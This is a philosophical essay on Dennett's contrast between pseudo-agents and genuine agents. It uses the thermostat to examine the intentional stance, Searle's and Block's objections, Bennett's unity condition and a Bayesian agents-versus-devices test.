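# Dennett on Genuine Agents and Pseudo-Agents: Thermostats, Living Things and Machines

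## What a thermostat does and why Dennett called it a pseudo-agent

An agent is something that acts, rather than merely having effects. A person who opens a window is an agent, but a hailstone that breaks one is not. Many things are harder to classify. A thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature and a plant grows its roots towards water, and people naturally describe both as trying to do these things. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true of anything so simple.

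The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) called thermostats "pseudoagents" in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), a short book on how minds evolved out of simpler control systems. In the same pages, he classed them as "intentional systems", along with cells, plants, chess computers and people. A pseudo-agent, in this usage, is a system that people can describe as pursuing a goal but that is not a genuine agent, meaning an agent in the full sense. Dennett relied on this contrast without defining it, and Vincent Torley, in *Artificial intelligence*, objects that a system without ends of its own cannot sensibly count as having a mind. The dispute matters most for artifacts, meaning non-living things that someone made for a purpose, because it concerns whether any of them could in principle be genuine agents.

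### One heating cycle

A traditional wall thermostat senses temperature with a bimetallic strip, two thin layers of different metals bonded together. Metals lengthen as they warm, by an amount ΔL = αL₀ΔT, where L₀ is the starting length, ΔT is the change in temperature and α depends on the metal. UCSB Physics' lecture demonstration guide, *Bimetallic strip*, gives α as 18 to 19 millionths per degree Celsius for brass and 10.8 to 12.5 millionths for steel. If a ten-centimetre strip of brass and steel warmed by five degrees, the brass would grow by about nine thousandths of a millimetre and the steel by about six if they were separate. Because the bonded layers can't slide past each other, the strip curls, with the brass on the outside of the bend. Its free end moves much further than either layer grows, far enough to work a switch.

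In most thermostats the strip is a spiral. Its fixed end is connected to the temperature dial and a source of current, and its free end sits close to an electrical contact wired to the boiler. Turning the dial moves the spiral, which changes the set point, the temperature at which the strip and the contact meet.

Suppose someone sets the dial to 20°C. As the room cools, the strip bends until it touches the contact, which completes the circuit and starts the boiler. As the radiators warm the room, the strip warms too and pulls away from the contact, which stops the boiler. The room then loses heat through the walls until the strip closes the circuit again. According to Explain That Stuff's *Thermostats*, this may take an hour or more, depending on the insulation and the weather. The room's temperature therefore drifts up and down within a narrow band around 20°C.

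Many thermostats contain a short wire, called an anticipator, beneath the coil. It carries current while the boiler runs and gently heats the strip, so the boiler stops a little before the room reaches the set point and the temperature does not overshoot. This works because the strip responds only to its own temperature, which also means that a candle held under it would keep the boiler off in a freezing house.

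### How machines came to have purposes

Engineers had used self-correcting devices since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century, but these devices became a philosophical problem only with a wartime essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour only by an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring what the object is made of. They counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, and tied the idea to voluntary action in people. Someone who decides to drink from a glass, for example, chooses that purpose, and the necessary muscles then move automatically.

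Not every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is built to behave without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purposes and runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no end state. A gun can fire at random as easily as at a target. A torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful because it uses negative feedback, in which signals from the target correct its course according to how far off it currently is. Rosenblueth and colleagues found the same pattern in an amoeba following a stimulus, and a more elaborate version in a cat that runs to where the mouse will be. They proposed studying machines and organisms by the same methods unless a qualitative difference turned up, and reported finding none so far.

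Five years later, in *Cybernetics*, Wiener compared the thermostat with a railway signalman, who gives an order to a distant switch and waits for an indicator to show that the switch has moved. The signalman is part of the feedback loop, but a thermostat works without a person because the temperature of the room governs what the boiler does next. Wiener added that a badly designed thermostat makes the temperature of a house swing violently, much as the hand of a patient with damage to the cerebellum overshoots a cigarette first on one side and then on the other.

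Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces these ideas to Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful attempt to build a device for predicting the path of enemy aircraft, but slightly overstates the case in judging that the 1943 essay erased the difference between machines, animals and humans. The essay also says that a study of inner structure "reveals deep differences" between organisms and machines, since organisms contain proteins and machines are mostly metal. It denies only that such differences bear on whether behaviour has a purpose. It also calls the torpedo's purpose "intrinsic", but this means only that the correcting mechanism is part of how the torpedo works. An engineer still chose the target. A thermostat easily meets this standard for having a purpose.

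### Three ways of predicting what a thing will do

Dennett credited Wiener with the first clear account of control by means of information. He himself approached machines from the point of view of someone trying to predict what they will do. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting a thing's behaviour. *Kinds of Minds* explains them with an alarm clock and a chess computer.

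The physical stance predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what we know of its material makeup. We can use it to predict that a stone, an alarm clock or a goldfish will fall when released. It applies to everything, but it is hopelessly impractical for complicated things.

Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing has a certain design and will work as designed. Dennett's example is an unfamiliar digital alarm clock. He looks over the buttons, presses a few and, without opening the case, trusts the clock to make a noise at the right time. This shortcut is risky because the clock may be broken or may not be what it seemed. Gardeners take the same stance towards seeds, and did so long before anyone understood the chemistry of growth.

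Someone taking the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and expects it to do whatever is sensible in light of both. One can talk this way about the alarm clock (it believes that the hour has come and wants to obey its owner), though Dennett grants that the clock is too simple to need it. The stance is more useful for a chess computer. The predictor lists the machine's legal moves, usually several dozen, ranks them from best to worst, and expects one near the top. Even an average player can rule out all but four or five. When only one move avoids disaster, the prediction is close to certain, and it requires no knowledge of circuits or code, because any competent player would make that move, whatever it was made of. Dennett observed in 1971 that the best programs were already too complex for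 their own designers to predict from the design. He added that people change stance freely with their role, so the machine's opponent treats it as a reasoner while the repairman treats it as hardware.

An intentional system is anything whose behaviour one can predict or explain from the intentional stance. The system need not really have beliefs and desires. Dennett dismissed doubts about whether it does as misplaced, because the calculation comes out the same whatever one calls the states. A thing counts as an intentional system only relative to somebody's attempt to predict it, and the decision to treat it as one is practical, "not intrinsically right or wrong". Jonathan Bennett remarks in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that this permissiveness brings thermostats smoothly into the story "and makes some people's blood boil".

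Intentionality, in the technical sense used here, is aboutness, the property of being directed at or concerned with something else. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of a belief, which can be about icebergs, although an iceberg is not about anything. Medieval philosophers took the term from a Latin verb for aiming. Intentionality need not involve doing something on purpose. A person who recognises a horse does not decide to do so, yet the recognition is about the horse. Dennett sets a very low threshold for aboutness and finds its crudest form in the fit between a lock and its key. He writes that we can "stretch a point" and say that the shape of a thermostat's spring represents the temperature of the room and the position of its lever represents the desired temperature. We can equally well deny it. Either way, the spring and lever embody information about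 temperature, and the thermostat uses that information to do its job.

The thermostat qualifies because someone who says that it perceives a room below 20°C and wants the room at 20°C can correctly predict that it will start the boiler. Someone who has only read the instruction leaflet will make the same prediction.

### The passage in *Kinds of Minds*

Dennett uses the word "pseudoagents" at the end of an account of how agency began. Before there were cells, there were large molecules that copied themselves, first RNA and then DNA. Dennett dates "the birth of agency" to these molecules because they were the first things complex enough to perform actions "instead of just lying there having effects". He says this is "not fully fledged agency like ours". There are reasons for what the molecules do, but the molecules are unaware of them, whereas people can weigh their reasons before acting.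 He also says that these molecules were not alive; to a chemist they are just huge crystals. In his account, then, agency of a sort is older than life, which bears directly on Torley's complaint.

Dennett quotes the molecular biologist Manfred Eigen to show how hard it is to avoid the vocabulary of action at the molecular level. Eigen describes a virus that must "arrange for" its own multiplication, with the help of an enzyme that "sees" a password and ignores other molecules. Dennett calls this poetic licence but defends it, because the molecules are systematic and sensitive to variation, and only novelties their ancestors did not regularly meet can "fool" them.

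Dennett next describes each cell as "a tiny agent that can perform a limited number of tasks", and about as mindless as a virus. Living bodies regulate and repair themselves through great numbers of small switches that passing conditions turn on and off. Dennett suggests that these switches resemble primitive sense organs, and that their effects resemble intentional actions because the effects come from "information-modulated, goal-seeking systems". It is "as if" cells and groups of cells were simple-minded agents, each serving its own narrow cause. He says the world is full of such entities, including plants, animals and their parts, but also many human artifacts. He writes that thermostats "are a familiar example of such simple pseudoagents". He then calls all these entities intentional systems, and describes the intentional stance as the perspective that makes visible their "agenthood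 (pseudo or genuine)".

The word "such" suggests that Dennett counts cells as pseudo-agents along with thermostats, because it refers back to the as-if agents of the preceding sentences, which are cells. A reader could otherwise take "pseudo" to apply only to artifacts, so that cells are small but real agents and thermostats are imitations. A later page all but rules out that reading, since Dennett refers there to the "agents (or microagents or pseudoagents) of which a living thing is composed". He does not seem to care much which of the three words he uses.

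Set side by side, his descriptions of agency look like this:

| Thing | Alive? | How Dennett describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying molecules | No | They perform actions, but their agency is not "fully fledged" |
| Cells | Yes | Each is "a tiny agent", about as mindless as a virus |
| Plants | Yes | "As if" they were agents like us, over evolutionary time |
| Thermostats | No | "Simple pseudoagents" |
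| People | Yes | Agents who can deliberate about reasons and act on them |

Dennett groups cells and plants with the thermostat, and he traces the beginning of agency to molecules that were never alive. His distinction between pseudo-agents and genuine agents, wherever he would draw it, therefore does not match the distinction between non-living and living things.

The opening chapters contain several hints about where Dennett would draw the line between genuine agents and pseudo-agents, but no criterion. "Fully fledged" agents are aware of their reasons. If genuine agency required that awareness, a newly hatched cuckoo that pushes its rivals' eggs out of the nest would fail the test along with the thermostat, because Dennett says the bird has no idea why it does so. Sentience, the lowest grade of consciousness, might distinguish genuine minds, but he complains that nobody has ever defined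 it properly.

Dennett comes closest to a criterion for real goals when he asks whether a chess computer cares about winning. The contrast between natural and artificial goals, he writes, should remind us that "all real goals ultimately spring from the predicament of a living, self-protective thing". An amoeba that heads for the nutrient-rich end of a dish is after its own good, not a user's. But "ultimately spring from" describes where goals originate and leaves open whether a thing that is not alive could come to have them, so the remark supports Torley less than it first seems to. Dennett does not press the point even for the amoeba. He asks whether it is seeking or only "seeking", and replies that we need not answer, because the organism is a predictable intentional system either way.

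Dennett also did not think that being an artifact settles whether something is a genuine agent. He and Haugeland had already discussed the conviction that a robot could at most create the illusion of being "a genuine agent", and they called the reasoning behind it a persuasive theme, "not really an argument".

### Three separate questions

Dennett's silence leaves three questions tangled together, and people who argue about thermostats often answer one while believing that they have answered another.

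Dennett's wording leaves it unclear whether pseudo-agents differ from genuine agents in kind or in degree. "Fully fledged" suggests a difference of degree, since a fledgling grows into a bird that flies, but "pseudo" suggests a counterfeit, and a forged banknote is not a genuine note of very low value. His account of evolution supports a difference of degree. When asked what changed between the first molecules and creatures with minds, he answers "Nothing sudden."

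Whether genuine agents differ from pseudo-agents in kind or in degree does not settle whether the difference coincides with being alive. A sharp break could fall among living things, for instance between creatures that can consider their reasons and creatures that cannot. A gradual scale could still start with the first living cell and exclude every machine.

If an agent must be alive to be genuine, a non-living artifact is ruled out by definition. But a living thing keeps itself going, needs things from its surroundings, and has a good of its own that events can damage. Perhaps only one of these features makes an agent genuine, and perhaps a machine could have that feature without being alive. Artifacts would then not be ruled out, even though the critics were right that something about life matters.

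## How Dennett turns a thermostat into a believer by degrees

The richness of a system's links to the world might separate genuine agents from pseudo-agents. Dennett made the case for this feature in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), fifteen years before *Kinds of Minds*. In 1971 he had held that an intentional system need not really have beliefs. *True Believers* goes much further, claiming that a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense of the word, and that there is nothing more to being one. The paper concerns belief rather than agency, but the two are hard to separate here because using the stance means predicting what a thing will do from what it believes and wants.

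### Why a lectern does not count

If a thing counts as a believer whenever treating it as one predicts its behaviour, almost anything seems to qualify. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational thing with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power. The person using it already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose the belief and desire to fit. Someone predicting a chess computer, by contrast, does not know its move before working out which moves are good.

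The computer scientist John McCarthy had reached a similar result two years earlier in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979). He argued that the beliefs we assign to a machine should be fairly consistent and change sensibly as new information arrives, and that the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Among assignments that explain the behaviour equally well, he preferred the one with the fewest beliefs. A stone neither changes nor behaves, so the best assignment gives it no beliefs.

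Lightning is harder to rule out. An electrician once told Dennett that he could protect a buried water pump by offering lightning a more obvious path to ground, because lightning always wants the best path but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. This was useful advice to someone who did not know the physics, and the lectern test does not exclude lightning. If anything does, it is the word "voluminously", since the electrician's approach yields one sort of prediction about lightning but thousands about a human being. Dennett never says how many would be enough.

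### What the thermostat's states are about

Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate an intentional system as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment. For the sake of argument, he grants it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. Some of the beliefs are about the room, others are about whether the boiler is running, and one is that the way to get more warmth is to start the boiler. McCarthy gave his thermostat only three beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and a single goal, and denied that it had any opinion about whether the heat was on. Their counts differ for much the same device, which suggests that little in the device determines how many beliefs it has.

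Dennett then withdraws most of the beliefs he attributed to the thermostat, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Strictly, we can say only that it registers some quantity A as too F or too G, and does K when it wants A to be more F. Nothing inside the thermostat determines what A is, so its states are about this room and this boiler only because someone connected it to them. If someone connected the same mechanism to different sensors and switches, it would control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train.

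Dennett next imagines giving the device more ways to learn about the temperature and more ways to control it. The table below lists these additions one at a time, though Dennett does not. Of the rival interpretations, only the tank and the train are his, and the rest are included to illustrate his reasoning.

| What the device has | Interpretations this rules out | Interpretations that still fit |
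|---|---|---|
| One sensor and one switch | Quantities that switching something on and off cannot control | The warmth of a room, the water in a tank, the speed of a train |
| An eye that picks out huddled, shivering people | The tank and the train, since people do not shiver when a tank runs low or a train slows down | How cold the people in a room are, or how frightened they are |
| An ear, so that people can tell it how cold it is | Fear, since frightened people do not complain of the cold | The temperature of any room that people use |
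| Facts about geography, from which it can conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold | A refrigerated warehouse, where workers are as cold in July as in December | Heated rooms in places that have a winter |
| The ability to choose fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping | Rooms that get their heat from a landlord or from the electricity grid | The room it is in, and close copies of that room |

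Logicians can state exactly why the right-hand column narrows. For them, a model is a way of matching a system's symbols to things in the world so that everything the system holds comes out true. Let S be the set of models for the simple thermostat, and S′ the set of those that also meet the requirements that come with an eye. Then S′ ⊆ S, because any model that meets the longer list of requirements also meets the shorter one. Adding requirements can therefore shrink the set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

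Dennett adds that the device and its environment come to constrain each other. In any one state, the enriched device needs a very specific environment to work properly, and a new environment moves it into a new state. A wall thermostat's mechanism would go on switching exactly as before if someone moved it to a water tank, but if someone moved the enriched device to a greenhouse, its eye and ear would register the difference and its internal states would change to suit.

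Eventually only one interpretation is practically possible, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett uses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth to show that people are in the same position. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like ours except for some difference that nobody there could detect, such as the chemistry of what they call water. A person secretly swapped with their double there would never notice. A thermostat's "twin earth" could be a water tank, but a person's has to be a nearly perfect replica of everything they have ever dealt with. McCarthy compared assigning beliefs to solving a cryptogram. A very short one may have several solutions, but people almost never find two for a long one.

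Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat becomes something that really represents the world. Fancier thermostats have more demanding representations than simple ones, household robots would have still more demanding ones, and human beings are at the far end of the same series.

Some steps in Dennett's series are larger than his conclusion suggests. For people to tell the device how cold it is through an ear, the device must understand speech, and Dennett himself admits that general-purpose vision would take "vast complications" inside. His argument shows that no addition forces us to say representation begins there, but not that every addition is small. Someone who thinks understanding language makes a fundamental difference can accept his whole sequence and still say that representation begins with the ear.

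### What the Martians would miss

In 1971 Dennett had argued that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty by imagining Martians who understood us as well as clever engineers understand thermostats. They could follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing Dow Jones figure days in advance without ever mentioning a belief. If people were not believers from the Martians' point of view, being a believer would seem to depend on how limited the observers are.

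Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something that is really there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and correctly predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords. Countless other movements, even those of a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. A Martian could presumably calculate each one separately. But without the idea of ordering shares, it would have no reason to group them, and so it would not see why they all lead to the same result.

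Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. The human hears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to pick up some wine because he is coming home within the hour with his boss. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction but has to calculate the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a crash at an intersection five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success with so little information would look like magic. Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who makes a bet with a human is already treating that human as a believer. He doubts that any intelligent being could avoid taking the intentional stance towards itself and those it communicates with.

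In 1981 Dennett wrote that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed if they did is "perfectly objective". Two people can reasonably differ over whether to bother treating a thermostat as an agent, but they cannot both be right if they disagree about how much of its behaviour the stance would predict. Dennett's admirers on AI safety forums often read him as holding that agency exists only relative to an observer, so that whether a system is an agent has no observer-independent answer. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a detailed summary of the 1981 paper for LessWrong readers, offers the paper as a remedy for confused discussions of agency. The observer-relative reading fits what Dennett wrote in 1971, but in 1981 he conceded that he had sometimes invited it and said that he wanted to discourage it.

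The forum reading is right in some cases. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett says there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, and he allows that two rival interpretations of one person may do equally well. He also doesn't say how much success makes something a believer, so anyone who wants a cut-off has to choose one, though we don't get to choose where each system falls on the scale.

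The Martian story also suggests telling thermostats from people by asking what someone who refused to take the intentional stance would miss. With a wall thermostat, they would miss very little, since an engineer can predict every click from the design and see what all such devices have in common. This idea can be turned into a test using Jonathan Bennett's condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, that a goal should unify behaviour which no single mechanism explains.

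### A second scale: having reasons and knowing them

A system could have very rich links to the world and still have no idea why it does what it does. Dennett said in *Kinds of Minds* that fully fledged agents are aware of their reasons, so his account there needs another scale besides the richness of those links.

The scale begins with reasons that nobody has in mind. When a fox approaches the nest of a plover, a small ground-nesting bird, the plover may flutter away as if it had a broken wing and so lead the fox off. There is a good reason for this, since foxes chase easy prey, but the bird does not have to understand it. Natural selection favoured birds that behaved this way. Dennett calls such a reason a "free-floating rationale". It explains why the behaviour exists, although neither the bird nor anything else ever represented it.

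He then describes four kinds of creature, each better than the last at finding good actions. Darwinian creatures have designs fixed at birth, and those with bad designs die out. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat whatever brings a reward. They can learn within a lifetime, but only if their first mistake does not kill them. Popperian creatures test possible actions against an inner model of the world before acting, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, lets their hypotheses die in their stead. Dennett thinks that mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates can do this to some extent. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also borrow tools for thinking from their culture, above all words. Words let them ask themselves what they are doing and why, and tell others the answer.

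Artifacts are hard to place in this scheme. A thermostat does not reproduce, so it is not even a Darwinian creature, and it does not learn. There is a reason why it starts the boiler at 19°C, but the engineer represented that reason, not the thermostat. A chess computer that explores lines of play before choosing a move does what makes a creature Popperian, possibly without any of the trial-and-error learning that came earlier in evolution. Machines can evidently skip stages that living things went through in order.

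A system can also rank high on one of the two scales and low on the other. The device in the last row of the table is far better connected to its surroundings than the one in the first, but it need not represent why a warm room is worth having. It could be an excellent Popperian planner about boilers and fuel prices and still be unable to consider whether anyone is home to benefit. Nothing in the 1981 argument guarantees that a system with enough links to the world will also come to consider its reasons. If genuine agency requires considering one's reasons, rich links alone are not enough for it.

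### Searle's demand that minds differ from thermostats

McCarthy had written that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs", partly, he admitted, to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) replied that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. He held that any theory that contradicts this is thereby refuted. We wanted to know what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, he wrote, and a theory that attributes minds to all of them cannot explain the difference. He added that the distinction must be intrinsic to the systems, because otherwise an observer could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

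Searle also argues that a real belief can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or hesitant, and that the "hunk of metal on the wall" is not a candidate for having such beliefs. He suggests that people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes and people extend their own intentionality to them.

McCarthy answered in a draft of *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machines. In his view, ascribing beliefs makes sense only when it is the best way to express what somebody knows about a system, as when an adult tells a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with zero or one member, but a number system without 0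 and 1 would be worse.

This is a good answer to the charge that minds would be everywhere, but it does not supply an intrinsic difference, since "the best way to express what somebody knows" depends on who that somebody is. Dennett's Martian example meets that demand better. The pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour is there whether or not anyone notices it, and a thermostat has hardly any such pattern, so we can put thermostats and people on one scale and still distinguish them. Searle's list of nervous and dogmatic beliefs even fits such a scale quite well, because a belief can be hesitant only in a system that has other beliefs to set against it.

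Searle has a more serious objection to the enriched thermostat. In his best-known thought experiment, he imagines sitting in a locked room and answering questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching one set of symbols to another. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer following the same rules would not understand it either. He then considers a robot with a television camera and motors, much like Dennett's device, which has eyes and can act. He argues that if the camera only sent more Chinese symbols into the room, and his output moved the robot's arms, he would still be following rules without knowing what the symbols were about. On this view, adding more links to the world would never produce understanding.

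Searle's critics replied that he should look for understanding in the whole system, of which the man is only one part. Likewise, a bimetallic strip keeps a room warm only together with the contact and the boiler. Searle responded that the man would still understand nothing even if he memorised all the rules and carried out the whole procedure in his head. Neither side can easily persuade the other, because Searle treats understanding as something the man could report and Dennett treats it as a matter of how the whole system copes with its surroundings. Searle's argument, if it works, shows that enriching a system by means of a program does not give it understanding, but it does not show that only living things can understand. He allows that an artificial machine with the right causal powers could think, and he regards which materials have those powers as an empirical question.

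### Block's look-up table

In 1981 Ned Block attacked the link between behaviour and intelligence from another direction. He argued against the idea, which grew out of the Turing test, that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible answers to whatever anyone says. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, since English has finitely many words. The programmers might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence A, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds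 the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer has already thought of any clever pun it types. He argues that programmers could in principle control a robot in the same way, since sense organs that register only finitely many differences can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time.

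During that hour, the intentional stance would work about as well for predicting the machine as for predicting Aunt Bertha. If being reliably and voluminously predictable in this way is all it takes to be a believer, the machine seems to be one.

Dennett does not mention Block in *True Believers*, but the paper contains material for a reply. As designers give a system more inputs or more behaviour to control, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. The brain is finite, compact and fast, yet it goes on learning almost without limit, so it must represent things very economically. Dennett offers this as a reason to take seriously the idea that the brain uses something like an inner language, but it also counts against a machine that stores every reply separately.

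Block himself provides numbers that show the size of the problem. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

whereas the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block also describes a more economical machine that stores just one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's fifty sentences then multiply the possibilities, which gives (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰. If each stored reply took up a single atom, the universe could hold the replies needed for a fifth question, about 10⁷⁵. A sixth question would require 10⁹⁰, ten billion times as many as there are atoms. Aunt Bertha can answer a sixth question without difficulty.

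Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggests that a simpler vocabulary and a few conversational tricks might postpone the combinatorial explosion long enough for a machine to do as well as most people. He says that opponents who define intelligence as giving sensible answers without an explosion have accepted his main point, that what goes on inside matters.

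I take this to be decisive against the letter of Dennett's definition, unless one is prepared to call the table a believer.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a machine that looks up its replies in a table would have beliefs and intelligence, because evolution selected brains mainly for how their outputs depend on their inputs, whatever the wiring in between. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, is more cautious. He argues that if a computer model of a human mind were possible, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table without anyone composing the replies. The table might then be an optimised version of an intelligent program, so nobody could dismiss it as obviously mindless.

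The reply from combinatorial explosion is enough for anything we could actually build or meet. Pelczar agrees that the full machine would need more resources than the physical universe contains, and the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes a paper arguing that no machine could pass the Turing test by memorisation. Long and varied success in predicting a system from the intentional stance is therefore strong evidence that the system has rich internal organisation, though the success is not the same thing as the organisation.

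### Can a difference of degree be a real distinction?

Dennett says that thermostats and people differ in degree, but so greatly that understanding how a thermostat works helps very little in understanding a person. McCarthy's cryptograms show how both claims can be true, though critics may suspect a contradiction. A three-letter cryptogram could have many solutions, while one of three thousand letters almost certainly has only one, yet no particular letter turns an ambiguous cryptogram into one with a single solution. This difference lies in the texts themselves and does not depend on anyone trying to read them.

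We cannot use a scale of this kind to classify cases in the middle. Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that danger has passed, but nothing in his account determines whether a clam is a simple genuine agent or an elaborate pseudo-agent. Anyone who needs a yes or no, for instance to decide who is responsible for some harm, will have to consider something else as well. The word "pseudo" also becomes misleading, because it implies a fake, and on this account a thermostat differs from a genuine agent only in degree.

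Torley read Dennett correctly about artifacts. The device in the table is a non-living artifact in every row, and under Dennett's argument it could become as well connected to the world as a person is. The additions don't change its goal. In the last row, as in the first, it keeps the room warm because its builders wanted a warm room.

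## Tests for when a goal explains more than a simple mechanism

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests to help decide the cases that Dennett's scale leaves open. Most of these tests start from the idea that a goal belongs in an explanation if it accounts for something about a thing's behaviour that a simple description of the mechanism would miss.

### Bennett's unity condition

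Every movement an animal makes presumably has a chemical explanation, and chemistry is deeper and more precise than talk about what the animal wants. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Jonathan Bennett asked why anyone should ever prefer the talk about wants. He finds two answers in Dennett, that we often don't know the chemistry and that we need no justification because we are free to look at the animal however we like. Bennett offers a better answer, that a goal can group together episodes that have nothing else in common. Someone who knows that an animal is after food can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, without knowing whether it will run or dig. Bennett's "unity condition" says that talk of wants and beliefs is legitimate only if it unites episodes that no single mechanical description covers.

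He illustrates it with an imaginary aquatic animal that waves its tentacles and then brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. This may well get it food, but the rule linking the chemical to the movement already explains every case, so a desire for food would explain nothing more.

Another animal gets food in many ways. It may respond to a smell or a sound, and it may run, swim or climb. No single stimulus or pattern of movement is present every time. The cases are alike only in that the animal can get food and moves in a way that gets it, so anyone describing the behaviour without mentioning food could only list the cases one by one.

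Real animals also make mistakes, so Bennett loosens the description. The animal's surroundings only have to resemble, as far as it can tell, those where it could get food, and its movement has to be one that would probably work there. Suppose an animal usually catches flies but occasionally snaps up a piece of windblown bark. If it has other ways of catching flies and ignores bark at all other times, we have grounds for saying that it wants flies and mistook the bark for one.

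The rule "when the strip is colder than the set point, the contact closes" covers everything a wall thermostat does, so the thermostat fails the unity condition, as the tentacled animal did. Bennett suggests that this may be why people feel it is wrong to talk about a thermostat's wants. He still ranks it above a vending machine. At minimum, he says, a thing with a goal does A because it wants G and thinks that A is the way to get G. We can fit a thermostat into that pattern, with a room at the right temperature as G, but not an ordinary vending machine, because nothing it does brings coins into it.

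Bennett remarks that his point concerns only how complex a thing's behaviour is, and in what way, and "has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artifacts". The tentacled animal fails the test, and a machine can pass it. Dennett's enriched thermostat, which buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping, would do much better than the ordinary one because its actions have little in common except that they keep the room warm.

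A goal should also help us predict new episodes. Bennett gives two possible reasons to expect that an animal which has so far got food by running and climbing will dig when that is the only way to get it. Evolution may have left it with many separate mechanisms because each of them got its ancestors food, or it may have learned for itself what works. Either would make it more than a coincidence that its various habits all lead to food. He mentions that one form of special creation would also explain this, but doesn't pursue the idea. Artifacts, however, normally do have a creator. If an engineer gives a machine a dozen ways of keeping a room warm because they keep it warm, we can reasonably expect a thirteenth that we have not yet seen in action to keep it warm too.

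Bennett does not say how to count mechanisms. A complete wiring diagram of the food-seeking animal's brain would be a single mechanical description that covers every episode. He must mean that no reasonably simple description covers them all, but he offers no measure of simplicity.

### Agents and devices

Computer scientists later supplied such a measure. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the question as a choice between two hypotheses about the same behaviour. If the thing is a "device", its outputs follow directly from its inputs by some rule. If it is an "agent", it has a goal and usually does whatever best serves that goal, with some mistakes. An observer starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of one half, and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

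P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the behaviour if it came from an agent, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. M_d is the probability of the behaviour if it came from a device, averaged over all the rules the observer considers. In one version, simpler goals and rules get more weight in these averages. A description ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it.

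Orseau and colleagues take three examples from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. For a game-playing program, the goal is the simpler description. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, contains a network that can choose strong moves by reacting to the position, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would still consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. The thermostat is "on the knife edge" between the two cases because the rule "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the set point" are about equally simple.

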